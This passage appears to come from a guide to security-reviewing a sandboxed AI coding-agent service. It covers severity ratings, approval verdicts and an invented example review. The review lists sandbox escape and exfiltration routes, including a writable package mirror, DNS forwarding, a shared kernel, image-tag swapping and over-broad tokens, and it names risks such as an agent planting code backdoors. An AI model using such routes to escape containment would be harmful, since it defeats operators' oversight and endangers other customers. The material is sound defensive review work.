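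The project's ast-probe program tests all seven layers from inside a sandbox. It can confirm, for example, that a program can bypass a proxy, but it can't detect monitoring on the host and may mistake some virtual machines for unprotected processes. It rightly leaves the credentials layer unscored if it finds no secrets to test. The guide recommends trusting the probe over documentation when the two disagree. That makes sense for a blocked connection but not for logs, because the best logs are kept where a program in the sandbox can't see them.

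The article also criticises the taxonomy for having no layer for what happens after a sandbox fails, such as stopping the agent and replacing its credentials. The logging layer covers what the operator records but not how quickly a person learns of a problem, so a product could score highly for logs that nobody reads for a week. The example company can cover both gaps with shutdown drills.

### Rating the findings

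Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says better models and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, while greater capabilities and access increase the possible damage. The reviewer should usually give more weight to damage because it is easier to determine. A test can show which repositories a token opens, but nobody can predict with much confidence how often an agent will try to misuse that token.

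| Severity | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| Critical | An agent could harm other customers, control the host or control plane, or get around the limits on the whole service |
| High | An agent could seriously harm the customer whose job it is doing, or the company could not respond in time |
| Medium | Harm requires another failure first, or the company can easily reverse it |
| Low | The finding reveals minor information or makes the system harder to maintain |

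If several findings together form a route to serious harm, reviewers should rate each one by the severity of that harm until a repair breaks the route. Otherwise, a team could leave five medium findings open without noticing that they add up to a critical one.

An average score can hide an open boundary. If the network scores 0 and the taxonomy's other six layers each score 4, the average is 24 / 7, about 3.4. A system that scores 3 at every layer has a lower average, even though its network is protected. *AI Code Sandboxes* avoids this problem by not combining its measurements into one score.

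For the example company, no average should offset any of these findings:

- A run can read or change another customer's data, or pass data to another customer's run.
- An agent can control the host, the control plane, or the rules and logs that apply to it.
- A run has an unapproved route to the internet, directly or through its transitive reach.
- A credential available to one run works for another customer.
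- The system starts an artifact that nobody approved.
- The company cannot stop a run or revoke its access.

Reviewers should also withhold approval if a test of any of these points is skipped or inconclusive, unless the company removes the possible exposure until it has an answer.

### Approve, approve with conditions or reject

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Approve | All claims in scope have passed on the running system, no critical or high findings remain, and a named person has accepted the remaining risk |
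| Approve with conditions | No critical exposure remains, and temporary limits contain every open finding; each limit has an owner, a passed test and an end date |
| Reject | A critical exposure remains, an essential claim is untested, or a condition depends on something the company has not yet built |

A condition of approval has to reduce the risk from the day the service starts. For example, a rule that the scheduler will not put two customers on one host counts if the scheduler already enforces it, but a promise to separate customers within three months is only a plan. If the company misses the end date, the approval should lapse automatically, because otherwise nobody has much reason to finish the work.

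The person who gives the verdict should not be responsible for the launch date. The reviewer can recommend accepting a risk, but someone with authority over the service should sign the acceptance.

### The example review

The results in this table are invented, like the company.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding | Severity | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's run cannot leave a message for another's | Run B found a directory that run A had created on the package mirror | Runs can write to the mirror | Critical | Download packages before the agent starts, and remove its route to the mirror | Run A cannot contact the mirror, run B finds no marker, and packages still install |
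| No run can reach an unapproved server | A name lookup from run A arrived at the reviewer's server | The resolver forwards unknown names | Critical | Answer only for approved names | The lookup does not arrive, but approved names still work |
| A flaw in the kernel that serves one run does not expose the others | All forty containers reported the host's kernel | Customers share a kernel | Critical | Give each run a microVM | Each test run has its own guest kernel and microVM |
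| Only approved images start | A new host ran a marker image after the reviewer moved a test tag | Hosts request images by tag | Critical | Request approved digests and check them at the start | Hosts refuse the marker image, even with the verification service off |
| A run can access only its own repository | The token's details listed all the customer's repositories | The token is too broad | High | Use one-hour tokens for one repository, outside the sandbox | A request for a second test repository fails |
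| A person approves new CI instructions before upload | A harmless test instruction reached a pull request without approval | The inspection program does not check CI files | High | Hold such changes for the customer's developer | The instruction stays out until the developer approves it |
| The company can stop a suspicious run within a minute | A night drill took 21 minutes | Stopping a run depends on an engineer answering | High | Pause flagged runs automatically | The run stops after 25 seconds |
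| Teardown removes outside resources | A test cloud machine remained after the control plane crashed | Nothing resumes an interrupted teardown | Medium | Compare active runs with existing resources every ten minutes | After another crash, the machine disappears within ten minutes |
| Runs cannot exchange data through the processor's cache | Tests gave no clear answer | Inconclusive | Critical until resolved | Keep different customers on separate physical hosts | Jobs from two test customers never share a host |

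The first verdict is to reject the service. Even if the company fixed the mirror, the resolver would still offer a way out, and any customer could still attack the shared kernel. The reviewer should retest after any fixes to check for side effects. Removing the route to the mirror might lead developers to allow direct connections to public registries when a package is missing.

Once all the retests have passed, the verdict becomes "approve with conditions". The company may run the service only if it keeps each customer on separate hosts, which will probably mean renting more, smaller machines. The condition lasts 90 days, and the head of the hosting team is responsible for it. To remove it, the company needs convincing evidence that runs on the same processor can't exchange data. That evidence may be hard to get, and if the company can't get it, it should make the separation permanent.

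Some risk remains after every repair. An agent might find an unknown flaw in the microVM software, or put a backdoor in source code that a developer then accepts. The company should record both risks, tell customers about the second and name the person who accepts each. The review can show that the known routes are closed and that a single failure would not immediately expose every customer, but it can't show that an escape is impossible.

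### When does an approval expire?

An approval applies to the system that the reviewer tested, so these changes should trigger a new review of the affected parts:

- a different isolation technology, or a major change to the kernel or virtual machine software;
- a new shared service, private network link or allowed destination;
- a new tool or tool server, or broader permissions for an existing one;
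- a new type of credential, or access to more sensitive data;
- a new writable mount, shared cache or form of saved memory;
- a change in how customers share hosts;
- a model with much stronger skills at finding software flaws;
- an escape or serious incident involving the same components, including one at another company.

A more capable model belongs on this list because it can defeat an environment that contained its predecessor, even if no setting has changed. The company should also review the whole service at least once a year, since several small changes may together have opened a new attack route.

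A system can become less secure even if nobody changes it. When *AI Code Sandboxes* appeared in May 2026, E2B's self-hosted software still defaulted to a Firecracker version that E2B had set 399 days earlier. The study could not determine which version E2B's own cloud service used. It found that engine developers generally released fixes for coordinated disclosures on the day the flaws became public, but an operator benefits only after the product adopts the new version. The example company should therefore check the versions on its hosts every day and suspend the approval if an urgent fix is overdue.

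Automatic tests can catch many other changes between reviews. After every deployment, and at least daily, the company can try the forbidden connections, search for markers from another customer's run, and check that a revoked dummy credential no longer works. Kubernetes' documentation for agent sandboxes includes a configuration that deliberately omits the isolation runtime setting, so operators can confirm that the cluster rejects it. The example company could submit a similar configuration after each deployment. If the cluster accepts it, the control plane should start no new runs until someone has found out why.
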